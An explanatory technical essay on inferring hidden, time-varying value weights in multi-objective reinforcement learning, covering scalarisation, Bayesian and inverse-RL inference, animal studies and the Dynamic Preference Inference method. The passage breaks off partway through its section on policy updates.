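# Value trade-offs as hidden, changing preferences: inference, exploration, anchoring and drift in AI agents

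## What are value weights, and what does it mean for them to be hidden and changing?

Value weights are non-negative numbers, adding up to one, that set how much each of several objectives counts in a decision. They are used in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to pursue more than one goal. A self-driving car, for example, has to trade travel time against fuel, and the weights determine how much of one it gives up for the other. For most of the field's history, a designer or user supplied these numbers. More recent work assumes that the agent doesn't know the weights, so it has to estimate them and may have to update its estimate as they change.

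In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent in a queue for food that either waits or cuts ahead at each step. Cutting ahead is unfair to the others, but an agent that always waits may starve. In their illustration, the agent initially gives most weight to morality, so it waits. As the deadline approaches, the weights on morality and energy become equal. Near the end, energy has the most weight and the agent cuts ahead. The simulation also includes shocks (a burst of new arrivals, slower service, a sudden loss of energy), and Cao and colleagues argue that no fixed balance between fairness and survival can handle all of them.

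### Returns with several parts

The agent in the queue collects five rewards at every step, not one. It gets a point for moving up and loses a point for each step of waiting. There are penalties for cutting in and for spending energy, and a bonus for reaching the counter before the deadline. Adding these up over time, while keeping the objectives apart, gives the vector return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

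Each r is a list with one number per objective, and the discount factor γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. Scalarisation turns this list into a single number, usually through the weighted sum ω·G = ω₁G₁ + ω₂G₂ + …, where ω stands for the weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine, where G is the expected number of kilos of each mineral, the weights are the (normalised) prices per kilo, and ω·G is their expected total value. The survey also notes that weighting the rewards at each step gives the same total as weighting the final return, so with known, fixed weights the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward.

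The weights start to matter when nobody has fixed them yet. In an example from *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008), a guinea pig runs a maze and can eat from only one of four stashes, which hold different amounts of hay and carrot. The last three columns of the table below give each stash's score for animals with different tastes.

| Stash | Return (hay, carrot) | ω = (0.8, 0.2) | ω = (0.5, 0.5) | ω = (0.2, 0.8) |
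|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

An animal should run to stash 1 if its hay weight is above 0.6, to stash 2 if it is below 0.4, and to stash 3 if it is in between. Stash 4 is never the best choice, because it beats stash 3 only when the hay weight is above two thirds, and at those weights stash 1 is better than both.

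One option Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, and the Pareto front is the set of options that nothing dominates. All four stashes are on the front, including stash 4, since each of the others has less hay or less carrot than it does. Yet no choice of weights makes a weighted sum pick stash 4. How much this matters depends on whether a good average is enough. A guinea pig that visits stash 1 on one run in four and stash 3 on the rest averages 0.7 hay and 0.45 carrot, which Pareto-dominates stash 4. But mixing is not always acceptable. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) observe that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines.

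Weighted sums also cannot enforce a strict ranking in which one objective always comes before another. Some researchers, such as Peng, Tian and Fain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, therefore use other functions of the return. Most work on changing weights still uses the weighted sum because it is easy to optimise and people can read the weights.

### Policies that take weights as an input

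A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. The guinea pig's rule (stash 1 above 0.6, stash 2 below 0.4, otherwise stash 3) is a very small weight-conditioned policy, because the action it selects depends on the weights. In larger problems, the policy is a neural network that takes the current state and ω as inputs. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. Each training episode draws a new random weight vector, and the learning algorithm scores the agent's behaviour by those weights. After training, a user can change the weights, even halfway through an episode, without retraining.

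De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that an agent can do well on the field's standard metrics while ignoring its weights, because those metrics mostly measure the outcomes as a set, not whether each outcome matches the weights the agent was given. Training can also narrow the range of weights a policy learns from. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a training shortcut can cause this by replacing the requested weights with the trade-off the agent achieved. A simulated hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps achieves much the same trade-off whatever weights were requested, so the network trains on a small cluster of weights instead of the full range. Even if an agent infers its weights perfectly, the estimate is useless if its policy doesn't respond to them.

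### Weights that nobody observes

Suppose the experimenter gets a new guinea pig and knows nothing about its tastes. Its hay weight is a latent variable, meaning that it influences what the animal does but the experimenter can only infer it, not observe it directly. Before the first run, the experimenter might consider every hay weight from 0 to 1 equally likely. This starting distribution is the prior. Then the animal runs to stash 3. If it always picks the best stash for its tastes, its hay weight must be between 0.4 and 0.6. The experimenter narrows the distribution to that range, and the result is the posterior.

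Barrett and Narayanan proposed essentially this procedure, in which each choice rules out some weights and the observer keeps whatever is consistent with all of them. Bayes' rule is the general version, and it also allows for evidence that is merely suggestive:

p(ω | evidence) ∝ p(evidence | ω) × p(ω)

The last factor is the prior. The one before it, the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the weights were ω.

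For a one-off choice between known returns, only the average of this distribution matters, because the expected value of ω·G is the average ω times G. An experimenter who had to pick a stash for the unknown animal would use (0.5, 0.5) and choose stash 3, however unsure they were. The spread of the belief matters when the agent can learn more before the next choice, or when it acts on weights drawn at random from its posterior.

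Suppose the same animal runs to stash 1 a month later. That choice fits only a hay weight of at least 0.6, so the only weight that fits both runs is 0.6, where the two stashes tie. The animal may have made a mistake, or its tastes may have changed. If its tastes changed, the weights are non-stationary and the older run is now misleading evidence. An observer who allows for mistakes but assumes constant tastes may settle on a weight in between that was wrong in both months.

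A third explanation is that someone moved the food. Hayes and colleagues keep this possibility separate from the others, because preferences and the environment can each change while the other stays the same.

To let weights move, Cao and colleagues assume that today's weights depend on yesterday's and on circumstances the agent does not fully observe:

ω_t ~ p(ω_t | ω_{t−1}, ξ_t)

The symbol ~ means "is a draw from", and ξ_t stands for things like urgency, risk or scarcity of energy at time t. The agent never sees ω_t. It keeps a belief about it, based on a short window of recent states, and updates that belief like this:

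new belief in ω_t ∝ p(latest state | ω_t) × belief in ω_t before that state

In a textbook version of this update, the second factor is the previous posterior after some blurring, to allow for changes the agent could not see. More blurring makes the agent quicker to follow a real change, but also quicker to follow noise. (Cao and colleagues do not model ξ_t explicitly and leave a learned network to absorb its effects.)

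With no blurring, the weights stay fixed, and the model is close to one that Barrett and Narayanan described in 2008. In the 2008 model, however, the agent doesn't know which objective is the true one, and the weights are the probabilities that each one is. Hayes and colleagues add that the agent will never receive an observation that settles this, because the "true objective" does not exist. In the newer model, the weights themselves are unknown, and the agent has a probability distribution over them.

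I think the likelihood is the part to watch here.

Cao and colleagues state that ω does not affect how their simulated worlds run, so p(latest state | ω_t) describes the agent's internal model and not the world. The designer therefore chooses what counts as evidence for a weight.

### Whose weights?

Researchers use the word "preference" for at least three different things, and what counts as a mistake differs between them.

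Sometimes the weights are the agent's own. In Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), the method Cao and colleagues built for the queue, an agent infers its own current weights. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), Liu, Tan and colleagues trained an outer network to choose weights over achievement, energy and safety from the current state, while a frozen weight-conditioned policy did the acting. The outer network was rewarded only for a higher goal such as long-term survival, so weights are good if they help the agent reach that goal. In their exploration game, an agent can do better by gathering energy first and turning to achievement once energy can no longer be replenished. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a controller for teams that computes each agent's weights at every step from its local view.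 These last two designs calculate the weights directly and keep no posterior over them, and neither involves a person whose wishes the weights could misrepresent.

In other work, the weights belong to a user, and the agent's estimate of them can be wrong. *Spectral Souping* (2026) considers language-model users who differ in how much they care about qualities such as conciseness and factual accuracy, and whose weights the model does not know beforehand. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI project manager working for a stakeholder who weighs cost, speed and quality, may reveal those weights only partly, and can re-rank them during the project.

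The weights can also be part of the task. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) introduces a game called Minecart, in which an agent mines ores and sells them at fluctuating prices. If fuel becomes more expensive, a fast trip may no longer be worth it. The right weights change with the prices even though nobody's values have changed, and the agent can read them from the price list.

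A change in the task is easy to confuse with a change in the weights because both can have the same effect on an agent's scores. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to speed and to saving energy, and every action starts using twice as much energy. Its total score is now 0.5 × speed − 0.5 × 2 × energy, which is 1.5 times what it would be with the original energy use and weights of one third on speed and two thirds on saving energy. Both changes produce the same ranking of actions, so an observer cannot distinguish them from behaviour alone. Cao and colleagues' experiments include changes of this kind in a simulated running robot, where an "energy drought" doubles the penalty for effort and a "speed surge" multiplies the reward for speed by 1.5. Their motivating example is a person whose priorities shift, and their method infers the agent's own weights, but some of their tests change the task.

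### From fixed weights to inferred ones

In early methods, the designer set the priorities. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) compared outcomes using an ordering fixed in advance. In 2008, Barrett and Narayanan found that most work before 2005 also assumed constant preferences.

*Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005) lets the weights vary over time. The agent stores a small number of policies with their vector returns. When new weights arrive, it rescores the stored returns, picks the policy that scores best, and improves it. This works because a few policies can cover infinitely many weight vectors. Barrett and Narayanan computed the best policies for all weights at once, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Abels and colleagues replaced the stored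 policies with a single network, and trained it on past weights as well as current ones so that it could still act well when old priorities returned.

In all of these methods, somebody still tells the agent what the weights are. Roijers and colleagues state that an agent may not know the next step's weights while it is learning, but must have them by the time it acts.

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained one network for all weights, then gave it new tasks, some with the weights specified and some with them hidden. When the weights were hidden, the agent saw only single-number rewards and had to search for the weights that explained them, which it could do reasonably well from a few attempts. Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa (2023), in *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences*,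 made preferences part of the state and let them change over time according to their own dynamics, with constant weights as a limiting case. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a decision-maker's weights from observed behaviour, an idea Barrett and Narayanan had sketched fifteen years earlier.

DPI treats the weights as both hidden and changing, and has the agent infer its own. The agent must work out what to prioritise now from its recent history and its estimates of the vector return, because it isn't given the weights and has no other decision-maker to watch.

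## Does a shift in the weights mean that the values have changed?

In Cao and colleagues' queue example, the weight on morality drops from 0.8 to 0.3 while the agent waits. This drop could have three explanations. The most natural is that the agent now cares less about fairness. Another is that its values have stayed the same and only its circumstances have changed. Or the agent may have learned more about values that were fixed but unknown to it.

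### Fixed values can produce moving weights

Suppose an agent's utility depends on how much energy it has and how fairly it has behaved:

u = ln(energy) + ln(fairness)

Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of energy or fairness adds less to u than the one before. u rises at a rate of 1/energy as energy increases and 1/fairness as fairness increases. Dividing each rate by the sum of the two gives the agent's local weights, which describe the trade-off near its current position.

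| (energy, fairness) | 1/energy | 1/fairness | Weight on energy | Weight on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The weight on fairness falls from 0.8 to 0.33, almost the same drop as in the queue, though the utility function never changed. The agent's choices change too. With 8 units of energy, it would refuse to trade half a unit of fairness for half a unit of energy, because u would fall from 2.77 to 2.55. With 1 unit, it would accept the trade, because u would rise from 0.69 to 0.81.

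Local weights are only reliable for small changes. The weights at (1, 2) favour swapping one unit of fairness for one unit of energy, but that swap takes the agent to (2, 1), where u is the same as before. So an agent with the right weights for its current state can still go wrong if it uses them to judge a large change.

If changed circumstances fully explain the shift, it is reversible, and the weights will return to 0.2 and 0.8 once the agent regains its energy.

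### Learning about values, and changing them

The other two explanations need one more number, k, for how much the agent values energy relative to fairness:

u = k ln(energy) + (1 − k) ln(fairness)

Setting k to 0.5 gives the same trade-offs as before. If the agent stays at (8, 2), its circumstances don't change, but the weight on energy still rises from 0.2 to 0.67 when k goes from 0.5 to 0.89. Perhaps k was 0.89 all along, and the agent wrongly believed it was 0.5 until it learned otherwise from experience. Or perhaps k was 0.5 and is now 0.89, in which case the agent's values have changed. Only a real change in values raises the question of whether the old or the new ones should guide the agent's decisions.

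Economists have argued for decades about whether real changes of this kind ever happen. Dietrich and List (2011) write that standard models of rational choice include no genuine preference change. People's choices change because their circumstances or information do. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, gives the example of someone who buys winter boots in January and ice cream in July, which nobody would call a change of values. Learning can also look like a change of values, since people often have to try a product to find out how good it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture, and these underlying aims are hard to determine.

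Jacobs notes that a sufficiently complicated set of stable preferences can explain any sequence of choices after the fact, if necessary by including a factor that nobody can observe. Assuming that preferences changed is no better, because that can also explain any sequence. Jacobs concludes that whether preferences are stable is, strictly speaking, a matter of definition.

This seems right about explanations that someone invents after seeing the choices, but less right about explanations written down beforehand. The logarithmic utility predicts the weights at energy levels the agent has never had, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

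Asking the agent whether its values have changed may not help either. Jacobs cites a proposal that people with limited attention may do well to treat new information as if it were a new preference. Conversely, someone whose preferences have changed may blame the circumstances in order to look consistent.

### Why behaviour often can't settle it

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Even when the reward never changes, more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, perhaps because it likes B or perhaps just because it dislikes A.

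Rewards that vary over time make the ambiguity much worse. Shehab and colleagues consider an agent that takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Suppose an observer knows exactly how likely the agent is to take each action a in each state s at each time t, written π_t(a | s). Then every reward function of the following form explains the behaviour perfectly:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

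Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is the discount factor. The function ν can be anything, as long as it is zero at the end.

Suppose there is no discounting, and a time-varying reward function subtracts 5 points when an agent enters a room at noon, then adds 5 points if the agent is in the room one step later. The two changes cancel, so the agent has no reason to behave differently, but the reward function now seems to describe an agent that dislikes the room at noon and likes it a moment later. Requiring the reward function to stay the same at every step would rule out most changes like this, which a time-varying one permits at every step.

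More data of the same kind won't help, because the formula already applies to an observer who knows the agent's behaviour perfectly. The observer has to see the agent in a different environment or make assumptions about how rewards change.

### What the mice wanted

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, chose to make assumptions. In their model, an animal has a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every location, and its reward at any moment is a weighted sum of the maps:

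r_t(s) = α₁,t u₁(s) + α₂,t u₂(s) + …

In the model, each weight α equals its previous value plus a small random step, which makes smooth changes more likely than jumps. Unlike ω, these weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. The fitting procedure alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed.

Ashwood and colleagues applied this method to recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. For ten thirsty mice, they found one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded the entrance, or "home". The water port was the most rewarding place at the start of a trip, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For ten mice that weren't short of water, they found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded leaving home. In both groups, the model predicted unseen trips far better than models with a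 fixed reward.

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the shift in the thirsty mice to satiation and fatigue. If they are right, the shift reflects changed circumstances, as it does when the agent runs low on energy. An even simpler explanation may be that the port was temporarily empty. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) reports that the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to leave even if it was still thirsty. The goal-map model's rewards depend only on place and time, so it can't represent an empty port and would instead register a drop in how much the mouse wanted water.

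The smoothness of the shift is also weak evidence of gradual change. The model fits a single path of weights to all the trips. If one mouse turned for home after four seconds and another after eight, the fitted weights would change gradually even though each mouse switched instantly.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes sudden switches instead of gradual change. In its model, an animal has exactly one of a few intentions at any time, each with its own reward function, and the chance of switching depends only on the current intention. On the same mouse data, this model predicted unseen trips better than the smooth one, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes the animals better than a smooth curve. The model divided the thirsty mice's trips into a "thirsty" and a "tired" intention,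 with switches from thirsty to tired more likely than the reverse.

However, their comparison changes two things at once. In a simulated test, their method did better even when both models had a single fixed reward, which they attribute to a better way of solving for the reward. That may also explain some of its lead on the mouse data.

Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing well, the experimenters moved the water to the other spout. The model included an "exploration" intention that appeared mostly just after these moves. The mice presumably wanted water the whole time and had to find out where it was, so the switch in the inferred reward probably reflects learning.

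Later models let switches depend on the animal's past. Ke et al. (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, found that this improved on models without history. Sheng and colleagues went further by using a small recurrent network, which can summarise everything that has happened so far. They tested it on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter, c, which goes up by one each time the agent hits a barrier. The chance that the agent switches between pursuing its goal and abandoning it is 0.15c, up to a maximum of 0.9. The network's estimates followed the counter, switching sharply after repeated barriers. On the mouse maze, the network scored −0.65 on unseen data, against −0.73 for Ke et al.'s model (higher is better).

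The frustrated agent's rule never changes. The agent suddenly seems to lose interest in its goal, but only because a counter went up. So an abrupt switch is no better evidence of changed values than a gradual one.

Researchers disagree about which account is right. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that gives each moment a single label can't describe overlapping behaviour, such as a mouse sniffing while it walks. They represent behaviour as a mixture of components whose weights can vary smoothly. For maze navigation, though, they too assume that the animal switches between separate strategies, each with its own reward.

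### Assuming few switches or shared features

Shehab and colleagues looked for weaker assumptions that would still pick out one explanation. One option is to choose the reward function that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the recording, extending each interval for as long as a constant reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They proved that this finds the minimum number of changes.

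It needs a lot of data. They tested it on a 5×5 grid where the true reward changed five times in 50 steps.

| Recorded trajectories | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

Ashwood and colleagues had 200 trips from their thirsty mice. Their data aren't directly comparable to the simulations, because the simulated rewards were random numbers with no pattern to exploit. But the algorithm never found more switches in the simulations than there really were. With too little data, it infers stable values where the values changed.

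The other option is to assume that the reward always mixes the same few features, even if the mixture changes at every step. This suits the logarithmic agent better, because its weights change whenever it uses energy, and a model that allows only a few switches would misdescribe it.

Shehab and colleagues tested whether rewards learned under the shared-features assumption carry over to new environments. They added barriers to the grid or made some squares sticky. The learned reward predicted behaviour in both new environments almost as well as the true reward did. In the grid with barriers, Ashwood and colleagues' method did worse than assuming that the agent would keep behaving as it had before.

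Even then, infinitely many sets of features fit equally well, and each gives different weights. To compare their results with the truth, Shehab and colleagues first had to line up their features with the true ones, which nobody can do for a real animal. A statement such as "the weight on water fell" therefore depends on how someone has defined the objectives.

### Is a single reward enough?

If a fixed utility can produce shifting weights, an agent might not need separate objectives. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising a single number could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. They say that this number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time" and attitudes to risk. They regard methods for handling several objectives as solutions to special cases that a general solution would also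 cover.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is instead the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They also note that brain regions that seem to put different goods on a common scale give food a higher value when an animal is hungry and drink a higher value when it is thirsty. They write that the "exchange rate" between drives depends on context, which they take to limit any account based on a single objective.

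The logarithmic example is a counterexample to that last step. Its exchange rate falls from four units of energy per unit of fairness to half a unit under a single utility function. That function can also define an ordinary reward. If the agent's reward at each step is the change in u, then without discounting the rewards add up to its final u minus its starting u. The only state information the agent needs is its current energy and fairness.

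Vamplew and colleagues have two stronger arguments. The first is that no single number, whether or not it is a weighted sum, can represent a strict ranking of objectives. The second is that an agent that sees only the total has to learn again from new rewards when the weights change, whereas Natarajan and Tadepalli's agent could rescore its stored returns. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a single reward might develop separate objectives internally, as animals did through evolution, but they think it is more practical to build them in.

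A single reward can be enough to describe an agent whose values are fixed. Separate objectives are most useful when the values themselves might change or when the designer isn't sure what they are. Experiments rarely test this directly. Cao and colleagues report that DPI did better than agents with fixed weights after sudden changes, but fixed weights are not the same as a fixed nonlinear utility.

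### Preferences that people construct as they choose

Every explanation so far has assumed that an agent has definite values at any given moment, even if nobody knows them. This may not be true of people. Research on constructed preferences, which Cao and colleagues cite as part of their motivation, suggests that people often work out what they prefer when they choose, and that how a question is put affects their answer.

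The best-known evidence comes from experiments on pricing, which Jacobs reviews. When offered a likely small prize or an unlikely large one, many people choose the likely prize but then put a higher price on the unlikely one. Their circumstances and information don't change in any relevant way between the two questions, and it is hard to believe that their values change and would change back if the experimenter asked them to choose again.

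Other effects of context are easier to explain. Jacobs discusses examples from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone may decline the last biscuit but take one from a full plate, which makes sense if they value politeness as well as biscuits. Someone may accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but decline if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because they learn something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine.

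Jacobs reports that people often choose inconsistently in laboratory experiments but rarely in data on what they actually buy. The purchasing data are a weak test, since incomes mostly rose over the period they cover, so people had few opportunities to contradict themselves. In one experiment, people who lost money because of their inconsistent choices began to choose consistently, so some inconsistencies may fade with feedback.

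This matters for any system that infers people's weights, including language models trained on people's judgements of their answers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that reinforcement learning assumes the same situation and action always earn the same reward, whereas human preferences drift constantly. They add that some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist at all, except as a convenient summary of habits, norms and duties. If the form of a question helps determine the weights, asking more questions of the same form makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate for the person in general. An assistant that asks a user to choose between two plans and one that asks them to price each plan could infer different weights for the same person on the same day.

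## How can an agent infer its own current weights?

In Dynamic Preference Inference, Cao and colleagues split the agent into two parts. An encoder turns recent states into a distribution over weights, and the other part chooses actions for whatever weights it receives.

This example covers a single step in the food queue. The state is a list of six numbers: the agent's position, the length of the queue, its remaining energy, the time left before the deadline, whether it has just cut in, and how fast the counter serves people. The agent can wait or cut in, and its five objectives are progress, time, fairness, energy and the deadline. The calculations below follow the paper, but the example's numbers are invented.

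### From recent states to weights

The encoder takes the current state and the two before it (H = 3). A single state includes the agent's energy but not how fast it is falling, so a short history helps. A recurrent network, which reads the states one at a time and keeps a running summary, condenses them into 128 numbers.

From this summary, the encoder calculates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of five hidden scores, z, one per objective. Each score has a normal (bell-curve) distribution, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

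ω_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_5))

Suppose the mean scores are 0.69 for progress, 0 for fairness and energy, and −0.69 for time and the deadline. Their exponentials are 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 5. Dividing each by 5 gives weights of 0.4 for progress, 0.2 each for fairness and energy, and 0.1 each for time and the deadline.

The standard deviations represent the agent's uncertainty. If each is 0.5, the gap between any two scores typically varies by about 0.7 from one draw to the next, which is enough to double or halve one weight relative to another.

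### Choosing among eight sets of weights

The agent draws K = 8 sets of scores, rather than simply acting on the mean, and converts each set into weights. For each set of weights ω, a network called the critic predicts the vector return V(s, ω) from the current state s and ω. The agent then keeps the set with the highest ω·V(s, ω).

Suppose that getting served before the deadline earns 4 points, and that the agent has a one in four chance of this if it waits and a three in four chance if it cuts in. Three of the eight candidates might look like this, with the objectives in the order progress, time, fairness, energy, deadline:

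| Weights ω | Behaviour under these weights | Predicted return V | ω·V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | Wait | (3, −3, 0, −1, 1) | 0.8 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | Wait | (3, −3, 0, −1, 1) | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2) | Cut in | (3, −1, −2, −2, 3) | 1.1 |

If the other five score lower, the agent adopts the weights in the last row and cuts in. It would have waited with the weights in the first row, which are the weights at the encoder's mean scores.

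Cao and colleagues compare this to a person who considers several plausible priorities and acts on the one that seems most promising. DPI also explores preference space this way, since the agent tries different weights as well as different actions.

They describe the selection rule as "exactly the envelope operator" from Yang and colleagues, except that DPI applies it while the agent is acting. The two methods also score candidates differently. Yang and colleagues keep the scoring weights fixed and vary only the weights that go into the network, to find out whether behaviour learned under other weights would serve the current ones better. DPI scores each candidate by its own weights, which favours weights that make the forecast look good. With the scoring weights fixed at those in the first row, waiting is worth 0.8 and cutting in is worth 0.6, so the agent waits. Under DPI, waiting is still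 worth 0.8 but cutting in is worth 1.1, so the agent cuts in.

### What counts as evidence

After collecting a batch of experience, the agent calculates the vector return from each step. Suppose the return from this step is G = (3, −1, −3, −2, 4). The agent was served in time and earned the full bonus, but its fairness return was one point lower than the critic predicted.

To treat this as evidence about the weights, Cao and colleagues need a likelihood, and they choose

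p(e | z) ∝ exp(β ω·G)

where e is the recent history and ω is the set of weights that z produces. The formula comes from models of human choice in which people usually, but not always, pick the better option. Here, it makes the history more probable under weights that give its return a higher score. The number β determines how much more probable, and Cao and colleagues set it to 1.

The prior is N(0, I), so each score independently has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is centred on equal weights, but a typical draw gives fairly unequal ones. Two scores differ by 1.1 on average, and a gap of that size makes one weight three times the other.

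Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant:

p(z | e) ∝ exp(β ω·G) × exp(−|z|²/2)

Here |z|² is the sum of the squared scores. The table applies this to three sets of weights.

| Weights | ω·G | Evidence factor | Prior factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 0.2 each | 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Encoder's mean | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Weights the agent acted on | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.49 | 1.61 |

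The encoder's mean and the weights the agent acted on have the same prior factor, because their scores are equally far from zero. The evidence favours the weights the agent acted on by about two to one, because they put less weight on fairness, which went badly, and more on the deadline, which went well. Equal weights explain the evidence worst, but they are still more probable than the encoder's mean because the prior favours them.

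exp(β ω·G) needs a normalizing constant to be a complete likelihood, because the probabilities of all possible histories must add up to one for any given weights. This constant would normally depend on the weights, but Cao and colleagues assume that it doesn't.

There is a way to justify the formula without this assumption. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with a loss, which is a measure of how badly a value fits the data:

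new belief ∝ exp(−loss) × prior

If the loss is −β ω·G, this is the DPI posterior. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls the multiplier on the loss a "learning rate" and notes that it controls how concentrated the posterior is, as β does in DPI. The drawback of this justification is that the posterior then describes which weights have a low loss, meaning those that give the agent's returns a high score, rather than which weights generated the history.

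Bissiri and colleagues also require that updating on two pieces of data together gives the same result as updating on one and then the other. DPI doesn't accumulate evidence this way. Its working version starts from N(0, I) at every step, although Cao and colleagues introduce it with an update in which each belief builds on the last. The past affects the current weights only through the three states in the window and what the networks learned in training.

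### What the encoder learns to maximise

The posterior's exact shape is hard to calculate because of the softmax. DPI therefore uses variational inference, which means that it looks for the closest match within a simpler family of distributions. In this case, these are the normal distributions that the encoder can produce. Training adjusts the encoder to maximise

β E[ω·G] − KL(q ‖ N(0, I))

where q is the encoder's distribution over z and E is the average over draws from it. The first term rewards the encoder for putting weight on objectives with high returns. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from the prior. Subtracting it rewards the encoder for staying close to equal weights and for not being too certain.

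When both distributions are normal, the divergence has an exact formula, which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) derives:

KL = ½ Σ (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − ln σ_i²)

In the queue example, this term is 2.3. About 0.7 of it comes from the means having moved away from zero, and the other 1.6 from the standard deviations being 0.5 instead of 1. So the term penalizes confidence as well as unequal weights. The paper's list of settings includes a multiplier of 0.1 on this term, which makes the prior anchor weaker than the formula suggests.

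The reason for maximising this particular quantity is an identity:

log p(e) = bound + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The "bound" is the training objective, up to a constant. The left-hand side doesn't depend on the encoder, so any change to the encoder that raises the bound shrinks the gap between q and the true posterior by the same amount. The gap can't be negative, so the bound never exceeds log p(e).

Training a network requires working out how a small change in its outputs would affect the result, but a random draw has no such derivative. The standard solution, explained in *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025), is to write each score as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from N(0, 1). The randomness is then in ε, so the effect of changing μ or σ is easy to calculate.

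During this update, DPI treats G as a constant, so the encoder can raise ω·G only by changing the weights. It is not rewarded for weights that would have led to better behaviour. By contrast, the weight-setting network of Liu and colleagues receives 1 point for every step the agent survives, however low the returns score under its weights.

Cao and colleagues write G as an estimate from the recent history, but their algorithm calculates it after the agent has collected a batch, using rewards that came after the step in question. The encoder sees only the three states up to that step, so in effect it learns to predict which weights will suit the upcoming returns. After training, it can do this without seeing any rewards.

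### Learning to act on the weights

The policy takes the current state and the chosen weights, and outputs the probabilities of waiting and cutting in. To improve the policy, DPI has to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, which depends on the weights.

DPI first calculates the surprise for each objective separately:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}, ω̂) − V(s_t, ω̂)

Here r_t is the list of five rewards, γ is the discount factor (0.99), and ω̂ is the set of weights the agent chose. The surprise is positive if the reward plus the critic's new forecast is higher than its old forecast. The advantage for each objective is the sum of its surprises from this step onwards, with later ones counting for less. The policy update uses a single number, the weighted sum of these advantages, ω̂·A.

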